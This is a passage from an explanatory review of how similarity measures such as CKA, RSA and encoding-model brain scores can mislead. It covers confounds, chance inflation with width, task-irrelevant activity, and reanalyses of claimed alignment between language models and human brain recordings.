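
Cui and colleagues remove this shared part by regression. They model each network's table as a multiple of K⁰ plus a remainder:

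K = αK⁰ + E, with α = Σ K⁰(i, j) K(i, j) / Σ K⁰(i, j)²

They do the same for L and compute the score from the two remainders. CKA requires an extra step because subtracting one table from another can leave a table that no set of activations could produce. They fix this by deleting the resulting table's negative eigenvalues and rescaling the rest.

If K = 3K⁰ + E_A and L = 3K⁰ + E_B, where K⁰, E_A and E_B are uncorrelated and equally large, the score is 9/10 before the regression and 0 after it. In the experiment with 20 pictures, the correction reduced the score of the random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the related networks from 0.95 to 0.72, so the related networks now scored higher, as expected.

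Cui and colleagues tested the correction on a larger scale. They trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block. They counted a pair as detected if it scored above the 95% range for random networks. They made some of these random networks by adding strong noise to the weights and others by shuffling the weights.

| Block | CKA (noise, shuffled) | Corrected CKA (noise, shuffled) |
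|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% |
| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The correction helps a great deal up to the fourth block but hardly at all in later blocks, where researchers usually look for object categories. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may really differ, because the two collections contain different classes of objects. They also suggest that the regression's assumption that input similarity simply adds to the rest of the table may fail in deep layers. Regressing out the preceding layer's table improved detection in deep blocks, but it discards everything the earlier layers contributed, as does using the layer below the beach unit as a baseline.

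How much the correction matters also depends on the application. In one test, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text. They expected a copy to stay more similar to the original model when a classifier had more difficulty distinguishing its fine-tuning language from English. The rank correlation between that difficulty and the measured similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. In another test, they used the similarity of image networks to predict which ones had similar accuracy on corrupted pictures, and the correction raised the rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

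The regression removes only the similarity that K⁰ measures, and for pictures K⁰ came from raw pixels. Like the pixel baseline for encoding models, this K⁰ misses what two pictures share when they have the same edge with its light and dark sides swapped. Two networks that respond to the edge in both pictures would therefore keep much of their similarity. Adding a second table computed from Gabor features to the regression would make it more like the encoding-model comparisons in vision.

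### Pictures in which different features have the same layout

Two networks can respond to different features of the same pictures and still score as highly similar. Suppose one network responds only to shape and another only to glossiness. Balloons and light bulbs are both round and glossy, while dogs are neither, so both networks would place balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. The features vary together with the category, as in an ordinary confound such as horizontal lines in pictures of beaches, and the distances between categories also match from one feature to the other.

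They tested how far this can go with a confound of one pixel:

1. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten categories, and measured how far apart it placed each pair of categories.
2. They searched for ten positions in the picture whose distances from one another correlated above 0.90 with the distances between categories.
3. They changed one pixel in each picture, at the position assigned to its category, and trained a second network on these pictures.
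4. They compared the two networks by RSA, on pictures with the added pixel and on pictures without it.

The second network classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was there and performed near chance when it was not, so it had learned to use the pixel and little else. The first network did equally well with and without it. Yet on pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the noise ceiling, about as high as for two normally trained networks.

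Both networks classify these pictures correctly, so both arguably represent the ten categories, but this does not explain their high RSA score. Dujmović and colleagues also trained networks on pictures where the distances between the pixels' positions did not match the distances between the categories. These networks classified the pictures perfectly too, but their RSA scores were much lower. The high score therefore came from the match in distances. Since two networks can both separate the ten categories and still get a low RSA score, a low score is poor evidence that they lack common categories.

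The same method worked with brain recordings as the target. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings of responses to 3,200 pictures in eight categories from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area. They trained networks from scratch on the pictures with a small white patch added, positioned to match the distances between categories in the recordings. These networks matched the monkey data as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified pictures.

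In both experiments, a search chose the pixel positions to fit the target. For a comparison with human IT cortex, Dujmović and colleagues instead placed the pixels by hand to match the category hierarchy. The pixels for human and animal faces and bodies lay closer to one another than to those for inanimate objects, and faces lay close to faces. These positions were enough to match the RSA score of a normally trained network, while random positions gave significantly lower scores. Any feature whose distances follow the same hierarchy could have this effect, and real photographs may contain such features. For example, Henderson and colleagues found that faces and animate objects are both associated with diagonal edges, and buildings and large objects with horizontal ones.

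These simulations prove that two systems can have a high RSA score despite having very different features. They do not show that a confound produced any published score, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. A version of the argument at a machine-learning conference, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, goes further and calls such confounds likely in the datasets researchers use. The experiment with nested categories supports this somewhat, but its pixel identified the category perfectly, and colour or texture in a photograph does so much less reliably.

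Regression is of limited help here, because researchers can only remove a confound they have measured. Cui and colleagues' correction would miss the pixel almost completely, since one pixel hardly affects the similarity between two whole pictures. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on several differently chosen sets of pictures, using pictures on which the competing models make different predictions, and changing the suspected feature while leaving the rest of the picture alone. In their experiment, removing the pixel was enough to lower the score.

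### Width, depth and the Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks scale up, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The main evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose as the models became more capable. If the hypothesis is right, high scores between large models are a sign of shared high-level content.

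But larger networks can also score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA averages above zero for two unrelated networks. Its numerator sums the squared covariance of every pair of units, one from each network. With a limited number of inputs, each pair has some covariance by chance, and squaring keeps these covariances from cancelling out. For two networks of width d with independent random activations on n inputs, CKA is about d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of about 200 and 0.89 for a width of about 8,200. Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers chance scores as a smaller width would, but the scores still grow with width. Reporting the best-matching pair of layers adds further inflation that grows with depth.

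To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which text goes with which picture and recompute the score many times, picking the best pair of layers afresh in each shuffle. They take the value τ that only 5% of scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

The correction leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold τ to 0. It can also reverse a ranking. For example, a wide pair of networks with a raw score of s = 0.91 and τ = 0.89 gets 0.18, while a narrow pair with s = 0.40 and τ = 0.16 gets 0.29.

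Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one set of activations onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
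| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

For each input, the measure that kept its trend after calibration finds the ten nearest inputs in each network and counts how many appear in both lists. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks share about 1% of neighbours whatever their width, so calibration has little to correct. More capable language models still share more nearest neighbours with vision models. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the distances themselves do not converge, even at short range. Comparisons of language models with video models gave the same pattern, though the trend in neighbours appeared only with the two larger video models.

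Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. Networks with the same distances between inputs also have the same neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. Their result is thus compatible with the original hypothesis but removes much of the support for it. Since the correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are above zero, it is fairer to call the evidence for convergence in overall geometry weak now than to say there is none.

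Shuffling tests only against the absence of any relationship, so it cannot show that the shared neighbourhoods reflect meaning. The evidence is better in one respect than a match between two vision networks, because a picture and its text have no pixels in common and the similarity cannot come directly from a shared input. But low-level features of the pictures could still correlate with low-level features of the texts. If the collection contains many maps, for instance, their texts may have similar wording and the pictures may all have thin lines on a pale background. A language model that grouped texts by wording and a vision model that grouped pictures by line density would then find the same neighbours.

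A stricter test would shuffle texts only among pictures that have similar low-level features and whose texts are similar in length. If the networks still shared more neighbours under the real pairing than under the shuffled ones, line density and text length could not explain the excess. Gröger and colleagues recommend similarly restricted shuffles when the inputs fall into groups, because ordinary shuffling is not valid in that case.

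### When one feature takes most of the variance

High-level content can also be present and barely affect the score. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that performs two independent yes-or-no tasks on the same list of binary inputs. One task depended on an easy feature, a linear function of the inputs, and the other on a hard feature, a highly nonlinear function. The network got both tasks right on every held-out test input. In its second-to-last layer, from which it computes both answers in the same way, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

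Object categories are also highly nonlinear functions of the pixels, so the same thing could happen to them. Suppose the easy feature is horizontal contrast and the hard one is "beach". Averaged over the layer, a low-level baseline would have an R² of about 0.50 and a semantic model about 0.05. A researcher who looked only at the raw advantage would conclude that the layer represents contrast and not beaches, although the network uses both equally. The researcher could detect the beach feature from the semantic model's unique variance, but only by treating a value as small as 0.05 as meaningful. Selecting individual units does not solve the problem, because the easy feature tended to explain more of the variance even in units with information about the hard one.

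RSA was equally misleading, because the pairs of networks it scored as most similar did not compute the most similar functions. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard task. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained only on easy tasks than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

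Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the imbalance. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another.

The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two units are enough to compute it, and they can do so in different ways:

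| Inputs | Units in network A | Units in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Network A adds its two units to get the answer, and network B subtracts the second unit from the first. Both are right for all four inputs. But only B's activity differs between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and only A's differs between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The networks' RSA score, computed with squared Euclidean distances, is −1, the lowest possible, and their linear CKA is 0.2. When Lampinen and colleagues took several such solutions into account, they could attribute more of the layer's variance to the hard feature.

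The same problem affects noise ceilings in brain research, which are often set by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people compute something in incompatible ways, that computation doesn't count toward the ceiling, so a model could reach the ceiling without performing it. Similarly, the easy-task networks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another.

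The exact percentages come from one small network, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar imbalances in transformers and convolutional networks, and also when a feature was merely more common in the training data. A low semantic score therefore shows that a category accounts for little of the variance, but the network may still represent the category and use it.

### Activity that has no effect on the output

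In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, both features mattered to the task. Activity that makes no difference to the output can affect the score even more. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analyse networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of changes to the weights that leave the output exactly the same affects the activity in only three ways:

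- *Scaling.* A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Tripling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three triples its activation and leaves the output unchanged. Its contribution to K becomes nine times as large.
- *Duplication.* Two copies of a unit can divide its outgoing weights between them. The contribution to K doubles.
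- *Addition.* A new unit with outgoing weights of zero does not affect the output, but it does add to K.

As a result, K has two parts, one from features the network needs for its function and one from features it could do without:

K = Σ γ_j f_j f_jᵀ + Σ η_k u_k u_kᵀ

Here f_j lists the activations of a needed feature for every stimulus, and u_k lists those of an unneeded feature. The weights γ and η are positive, and the network's function does not determine them.

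Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the effect with small networks that had learned XOR. The solutions fell into two families whose similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated with each other. They added an unused unit to a network from one family, then duplicated that unit and rescaled the copies. This made the network's table closely resemble that of the other family without changing what the network computes. Tables could be nearly uncorrelated even when the networks had exactly the same function, and highly correlated when their functions differed.

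Rescaling one unused unit can produce such a result. Suppose the features a network needs and one unused unit contribute equally large, uncorrelated similarity tables. Tripling the unused unit's activation multiplies its table by nine. The network's CKA with a copy that lacks the unit is then 1/√82 ≈ 0.11, although both give the same output for every input. Its CKA with an unrelated network that contains only the unused feature is 9/√82 ≈ 0.99.

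Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, build on this decomposition. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost every function has only one set of needed features, apart from their order and scale, which they call the essential core. The other features, which they call task-irrelevant, "can completely dominate the raw RSA comparison", and they show that linear CKA has the same problem. This happens when the unneeded features have much larger weights than the core, as in the example with the tripled unit.

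Some methods can correct for this. Theiss and colleagues show that, under some conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest weights gives a unique geometry, in which features count according to their contribution to the function. Yamins and Nayebi describe several procedures that remove the task-irrelevant part before the comparison. They also point out that duplication is not a problem for a linear map from one network to the other, because the map can reweight the copies. However, linear maps are flexible enough that a wrong model can fit well, as Avitan and Golan's simulations showed.

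Yamins and Nayebi are otherwise optimistic about similarity between networks. Their central theorems concern hard tasks, which force a network to use many of its nonlinear units, and minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two minimal networks solve the same hard task and a linear map relates their final representations, then in almost all cases their individual units match in earlier layers too. On this view, similar representations in good models are nearly inevitable, and the choice of similarity measure matters less than it seems.

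Whether this applies to real networks depends on the assumption of minimality. Large networks usually have many more units than their task requires, and Yamins and Nayebi leave testing the assumption to future work. The example with unused units also describes only what can happen, and neither paper establishes how much task-irrelevant activity trained networks typically contain.

A score corrected for task-irrelevant activity would show that two networks share the features they use, but those features need not be high-level. If both networks recognise beaches by the horizon, a horizon detector counts as task-relevant in both. Conversely, a unit could respond to beaches in every photograph and still count as task-irrelevant because the network doesn't use it. Researchers therefore still need a low-level baseline to find out what the remaining features respond to.

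### Vision models with equal scores on one brain area

Similarity scores also distinguish poorly between models of the brain. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. For each brain area, they used one set of videos to select each model's best layer and another to score it. They called a model effectively equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval.

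Most brain areas had several equivalent models, and these had little in common. The top group included V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video; CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions; and a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. By linear predictivity, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Someone looking at a single area could have concluded that any of these models represents what the area represents.

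Höfling and colleagues then asked how each model scored across all the areas. A region such as V1 in one person's brain is most similar to V1 in another person's brain, somewhat less similar to nearby early areas, and least similar to distant areas. These scores make up the region's alignment pattern. The researchers computed the same pattern for a model's layer and correlated the two. A layer that matches V1 should also match higher areas less well, as V1 does.

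The patterns were consistent from person to person and distinct for each region. No model matched human brains as closely as they matched each other, and models with equal scores on one area often had very different patterns. The V-JEPA models had among the highest scores on single areas, but their pattern similarity was low for most areas. Requiring a model to be equivalent to the best one on both criteria greatly reduced the number of candidates for most areas and ruled out the V-JEPA models for most areas.

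A likely reason is that one layer can contain many kinds of visual feature. A linear regression can then use edges to predict V1 and more complex features to predict a face area, so the layer scores well on both without resembling either. Höfling and colleagues suggest that moderate scores may largely reflect general-purpose features that any system acquires from natural images. The alignment pattern is therefore a useful check on whether a layer claimed to match a high-level area matches that area in particular.

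Höfling and colleagues sought independent support for the patterns by comparing them with the density of nerve-fibre connections between regions, but the similarity was above chance in only six regions. All the patterns also come from the same videos, so a feature that varies with category in those videos could shape the patterns of both brains and models. The analysis includes no low-level baseline. Recomputing the patterns after removing what motion-energy and colour features predict would show how much of a high-level area's pattern depends on those features.

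## What takes the place of Gabor features when the system is a language model?

For text, the low-level properties that take the place of edges and spatial frequencies are a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the rate at which its words appear. These properties affect a reader's brain activity whatever the sentence means, and they also affect a language model's activations. Researchers therefore use them as baselines, most often to test the claim that language models share high-level language processing with people.

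The evidence for that claim comes from encoding models that use the activations in one layer of a language model to predict people's brain responses to the same text. Many researchers call the accuracy of these predictions on held-out text a brain score.

In the most cited study of this kind, published in 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's three main results. GPT2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model trained to predict the next word, had the best brain scores and reached the noise ceiling in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores. Models with random weights did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms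 in the human brain". They also suggested that the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, may itself make computations more brain-like.

*Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models with fMRI recordings of people following a story. It concluded that better models develop more brain-like hierarchies, especially at higher levels of semantic abstraction.

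### Baselines for text and speech

The table orders the common baselines roughly by how much meaning they already contain.

| Baseline | What its features measure | Meaning it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | Number of words, and place in the passage | None |
| Word rate | Words per second or per brain scan | None |
| Sound features | Loudness over time, speech sounds and their rate, silence | Almost none, though speech sounds identify words |
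| Word frequency | How common each word is | A little, since "the" is common and "lagoon" is rare |
| Static word embeddings | One fixed list of numbers per word | The meanings of separate words |

Sound features matter when people listen. A text-only language model receives no sound, but its activations can predict responses to sound because long words take longer to say and speakers pause at the ends of sentences. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, points out that many fMRI studies since 2016 have included word rate, and often speech sounds and their rate, alongside semantic features. Nastase's group gives these features a separate penalty in a banded ridge regression.

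Static word embeddings, such as GloVe, are computed from how often words occur near each other in large text collections. They place "beach" close to "coast", so they resemble category labels more than Gabor filters. If they account for a language model's brain score, the model and the brain may still represent word meanings in similar ways, but the score isn't evidence that both combine words into sentences in the same way.

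The same baselines apply when the target is a language model's activations. A researcher studying a unit that seems to respond to text about beaches can leave out the baseline for sound but has to include the one for position, because many models add a different vector to the input at each position in the text.

### How shuffled splits leak information

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used, concentrating on two fMRI experiments in which people read short passages. Nine people read 96 passages (384 sentences) in the larger experiment, and six read 72 passages (243 sentences) in the smaller. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap, and the data contain one response per sentence for each voxel.

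Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training or test set at random. The second sentence of a four-sentence passage about a beach could then be in the test set while the other three were in the training set. A contiguous split holds out whole passages.

Shuffled splits leak information because brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to language. For example, a reader may be more alert during one passage than the next. The preprocessing removed drifts lasting longer than 200 seconds, but a passage of four sentences takes only about 36 seconds, so fluctuations of that length remain.

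Even a weak resemblance among a voxel's responses to sentences from the same passage matters. Suppose that a tenth of the variance in those responses is common to all four sentences of a passage and the rest is independent. The average response to three of the sentences, suitably scaled, then predicts 0.1² / (0.1 + 0.9/3) = 0.025 of the variance in the response to the fourth. For comparison, when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, GPT2-XL explained only 0.0315 of the variance in the larger experiment and 0.0371 in the smaller one.

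The orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM) has no linguistic content and was built to measure the leak. It starts with one feature per sentence, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for every other. A blur then spreads each 1 over the neighbouring sentences in the same passage, so the features record only which sentences were close together. With a shuffled split, the regression can use the responses to a passage's other sentences to predict the response to a held-out one. With a contiguous split, the features for a held-out passage are zero throughout training, so the regression learns nothing about them and OASM cannot predict the responses to that passage.

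On shuffled splits, OASM outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments. Feghhi and colleagues also computed how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance a baseline accounts for:

Ω = 1 − [R²(baseline + GPT2-XL) − R²(baseline)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

OASM accounted for 81.5% of GPT2-XL's score in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. These percentages are the shared variance from variance partitioning, divided by GPT2-XL's own score. Some of this shared variance may reflect meaning, since the sentences in a passage are about the same topic, but a shuffled split cannot separate a passage's topic from the reader's state while reading it.

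The choice of split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. Early and late layers scored highest on shuffled splits, while intermediate layers scored highest on contiguous ones. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in the larger experiment and −0.764 in the smaller one. A researcher who used shuffled splits to pick the most brain-like layer would probably have picked one of the worst at predicting responses to new passages.

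### What simple features explain in new passages

Feghhi and colleagues then used contiguous splits and added feature spaces in order of complexity. Besides static embeddings, they used sense embeddings (which distinguish a computer mouse from the animal) and syntactic features. To compute the syntactic features for a sentence, they averaged GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words. The table gives the explained variance. In the rows that begin with "plus", the regression had to include the newly added features but could drop earlier ones that did not help.

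| Features | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| plus static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| plus sense embeddings | 0.0260 | 0.0398 |
| plus syntactic features | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| plus GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

Length and position take up only five numbers per sentence, yet they reached 85% of GPT2-XL's score in the smaller experiment and 43% in the larger one. With static embeddings added, the baseline accounted for 90.1% of GPT2-XL's explained variance in the smaller experiment and 81.2% in the larger one. Adding sense embeddings and syntactic features raised these figures to 97.8% and 89.9%.

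Word meanings probably contribute to the brain score, since static embeddings added 0.0114 to the explained variance in the larger experiment, almost as much as length and position explained by themselves. The results therefore don't show that the score is merely an artefact, but they considerably weaken the claim that GPT2-XL predicts these responses because it processes sentences as people do. After all the simpler features were included, GPT2-XL added only 0.0051 in the larger experiment and 0.0024 in the smaller one.

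This may somewhat underestimate GPT2-XL, because its 1,600 features per layer put it at the same disadvantage as a large Gabor pyramid. Feghhi and colleagues used banded ridge regression to reduce this disadvantage, but they acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger with more data per person.

### Why a model with random weights predicts brain activity

Feghhi and colleagues explain why sentence length and position affect the activations of GPT2-XL even when its weights are random and it has learned nothing about language. The model adds a vector for each position to its input. Even if these vectors are random, they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar activations. Length has an effect because the model's activation function turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average more than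 zero. Summing the activations over a sentence adds this positive average once for every token (a word or part of a word), so longer sentences give larger sums.

Length and position accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained model explained in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller one. Adding the untrained model to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction for multiple tests. The untrained model's success is therefore poor evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

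### The wider reanalysis

The same group extended the work to 45 models and all three sets of recordings in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. *Nature Communications* published it in April 2026 as *Spurious alignment*. The preprint's abstract attributed the interesting connections between models and brains in these recordings "largely" to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The published abstract refers to "some apparent alignment" and states that many studies avoid these problems.

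In the two other sets of recordings, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) read 52 eight-word sentences, and five people in an fMRI scanner listened to eight stories. Hadidi and colleagues fitted a baseline of position and word rate to each set, and added GloVe for the passages, where it improved the prediction. All the figures below come from contiguous splits.

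| Recordings | Baseline | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance it accounts for | Where GPT2-XL adds significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences | Position | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 brain regions |

The figure for the stories means little because GPT2-XL explained almost no variance there. The other two figures replicated with three other language models. In every dataset, position and word rate also accounted for more than 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained.

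The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was also no longer significant when the comparison excluded static word embeddings, which ignore context and do poorly on both measures. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word did not have higher brain scores.

Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that models that read only from left to right beat those that read in both directions. On the passages, this result depended on how researchers turned the activations for a sentence's tokens into one set of features. When Hadidi and colleagues used only the last token, which is always the full stop, 51.1% of comparisons significantly favoured the left-to-right models, but fewer than 10% did when they averaged or summed over the sentence.

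Word position can be too strong a baseline. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word through a sentence, and the original study of those data linked this rise to the construction of meaning. A position feature predicts the rise whether the activity reflects meaning or only the number of words so far. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these two possibilities, so the 80% for these recordings is an upper limit on how much a position signal unrelated to meaning explains.

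### How far the critique extends

Nastase reviewed the preprint publicly and agreed that shuffled splits undermine core results of the 2021 study, but warned against applying this criticism to the whole field. Several laboratories already hold out contiguous stretches or entire stories. Hadidi and colleagues later checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one.

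Nastase also considers the three sets of recordings unusual. They are small, and two of them use short passages or isolated sentences. Other researchers have found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings of 100 people, in MEG recordings of 95, and in a small group who each listened to five hours of stories.

The choice of voxels may also favour simple baselines. The reanalysis covered regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. A voxel there may respond strongly to every sentence, which would leave little variation for a model of meaning to predict. Nastase offers this as a possibility, and Hadidi and colleagues list it among their limitations.

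### Scrambling the words

Another way to control for simple features is to change the language model's input and measure how much the brain score drops. Merlin and Toneva (2022) did this in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, using three small versions of GPT-2 and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They held out a whole quarter of the chapter at a time, so their scores do not depend on shuffled splits.

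They made two changes to the models:

- *Scrambling.* They shuffled the words within each stretch of 20 words before giving it to the model. The words stay the same, but the model loses their order.
- *Tuning.* They trained the model further on the other parts of the chapter, which improved its next-word prediction on the held-out part.

Let B be the brain score of the original model and T that of the tuned model, with B′ and T′ for the same models on scrambled text. The difference B − B′ removes whatever depends only on which words occur. It still contains the effect of next-word prediction, because scrambling makes the next word harder to predict. Merlin and Toneva therefore stopped the tuning at a point where scrambling hurt next-word prediction about equally in both models, and computed

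(T − T′) − (B − B′)

If brain scores rise in proportion to how well a model predicts the next word, the effect of prediction cancels out. Any remainder must then come from something else, such as the meaning of several words in combination. The remainder was positive for all three models in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus.

This design controls well for several low-level baselines. The normal and scrambled texts have the same number of words, and every word appeared for exactly half a second, so word rate cannot explain the difference. But the result is statistically weak. The effect in the inferior frontal gyrus had a p-value of 0.027 before correction for testing several regions, and was not significant after correction. The results from the three models are also not independent, because all three predicted activity in the same eight brains.

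The formula can also be written as (T − B) + (B′ − T′), so the result can be positive either because tuning helps on normal text or because it hurts on scrambled text. Tuned models did especially badly on scrambled text, with brain scores below those of the original model on normal text. Part of the remainder may therefore reflect how tuned models fail on scrambled text.

In a later experiment, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. These models did worse than matched brain-aligned models on a collection of more than 200 language tasks, especially semantic and syntactic ones. This is evidence that a model uses whatever information supports its brain score. But the training could have lowered the brain score by damaging information about individual words, which semantic tasks also need, so the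 result does not show that the content shared by models and brains goes beyond word meanings.

### Models trained on proteins

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether any transformer with a similar architecture and training task would predict brain activity. Parra used the 243 sentences of the smaller passage experiment and compared text models with three models that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The protein models had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. (These are correlations divided by a noise ceiling of 0.32.)

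The comparison shows that training on text matters, but GloVe also learned from text. One would expect the gap whether the brain scores came from sentence processing or from the meanings of separate words.

Leakage between training and test sets could also contribute. Parra used five 80/20 splits, apparently random, but didn't specify whether sentences from the same passage were kept together. If they weren't, a text model would have an advantage that a protein model lacks, because it gives similar activations to sentences on the same topic, and so to sentences from the same passage.

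Parra also found that removing the position vectors lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, and interpreted this as a sign that sentence structure matters. Sentence length could also explain the drop, and more simply. For left-to-right models, Parra averaged the activations over all tokens, and the average position vector for an eight-token sentence differs from that for a fifteen-token sentence. Removing the vectors therefore removes a cue to length, which Feghhi and colleagues found particularly important in this same experiment. Scores fell more for the left-to-right models than for the others, for which Parra used the activations of a single special token. Both explanations fit that pattern, and a baseline of length and position would help distinguish between them.

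The correlations also held when Parra reduced the brain data to 50 dimensions, so they are not an artefact of having some 200,000 voxels. This reduction does not address the number of model features, which allows a regression to overfit. That number deserves attention because, in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the dimensionality of a layer's activations correlated with its fMRI score at 0.86 to 0.96 for one participant, depending on the model.

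### Which words the prediction depends on

A brain score reveals little about which parts of a text produce it. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) traced predictions of brain activity and of the next word back to single words, using five language models and two fMRI datasets based on stories. Their main method, integrated gradients, moves the input in small steps from a blank text to the real one and adds up how much each word affects the prediction error along the way.

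Next-word prediction and brain prediction depended on largely different words. Of the words that carried the top 10% of the attribution in either task, only 10 to 20% did so in both, though this was still more than chance. Next-word prediction relied mainly on syntactic cues and on words at the very start and end of the context. Brain prediction gave more weight to semantic and discourse features. At a looser threshold of 60%, it drew on about 28% of the semantic features in the *Harry Potter* text, compared with about 13% for next-word prediction.

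This supports Merlin and Toneva's view that brain scores depend on more than next-word prediction. It is weaker evidence for anything beyond word meanings, because the "discourse" features mark types of word, such as characters' names and verbs of speech or motion, which a static embedding can identify without context. Words that carry meaning also tend to be longer and rarer than words like "of". Researchers could test whether the preference for meaningful words remains by repeating the analysis on only the part of the brain response that word frequency and static embeddings fail to predict.

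### Different recordings or different baselines?

The dispute over which layers and model types are most brain-like comes mainly from how researchers divided and averaged the data. Hadidi and colleagues got different results from the same recordings, and Nastase accepts their point about dividing the data.

Studies disagree about next-word prediction largely because they use different recordings. The link is absent in three small sets of recordings and present in several larger ones that use natural stories. Both findings may be correct, since better language models may have little room to outperform weaker ones on small sets of simple sentences.

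Parra disagrees with Hadidi and colleagues over some of the same passages, mainly because they use different baselines. A text model can far outperform a protein model and still explain little beyond length, position and GloVe embeddings. Merlin and Toneva use different passages and a different baseline from the critics. The effect that remains after their controls is also compatible with the reanalysis, in which GPT2-XL still explained some variance beyond the simple features.

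Embeddings that include context have outperformed word-level baselines in at least one comparison, although it concerned pictures. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports that, in every brain region tested, embeddings of whole captions matched responses to photographs better than the averaged embeddings of the captions' individual words.

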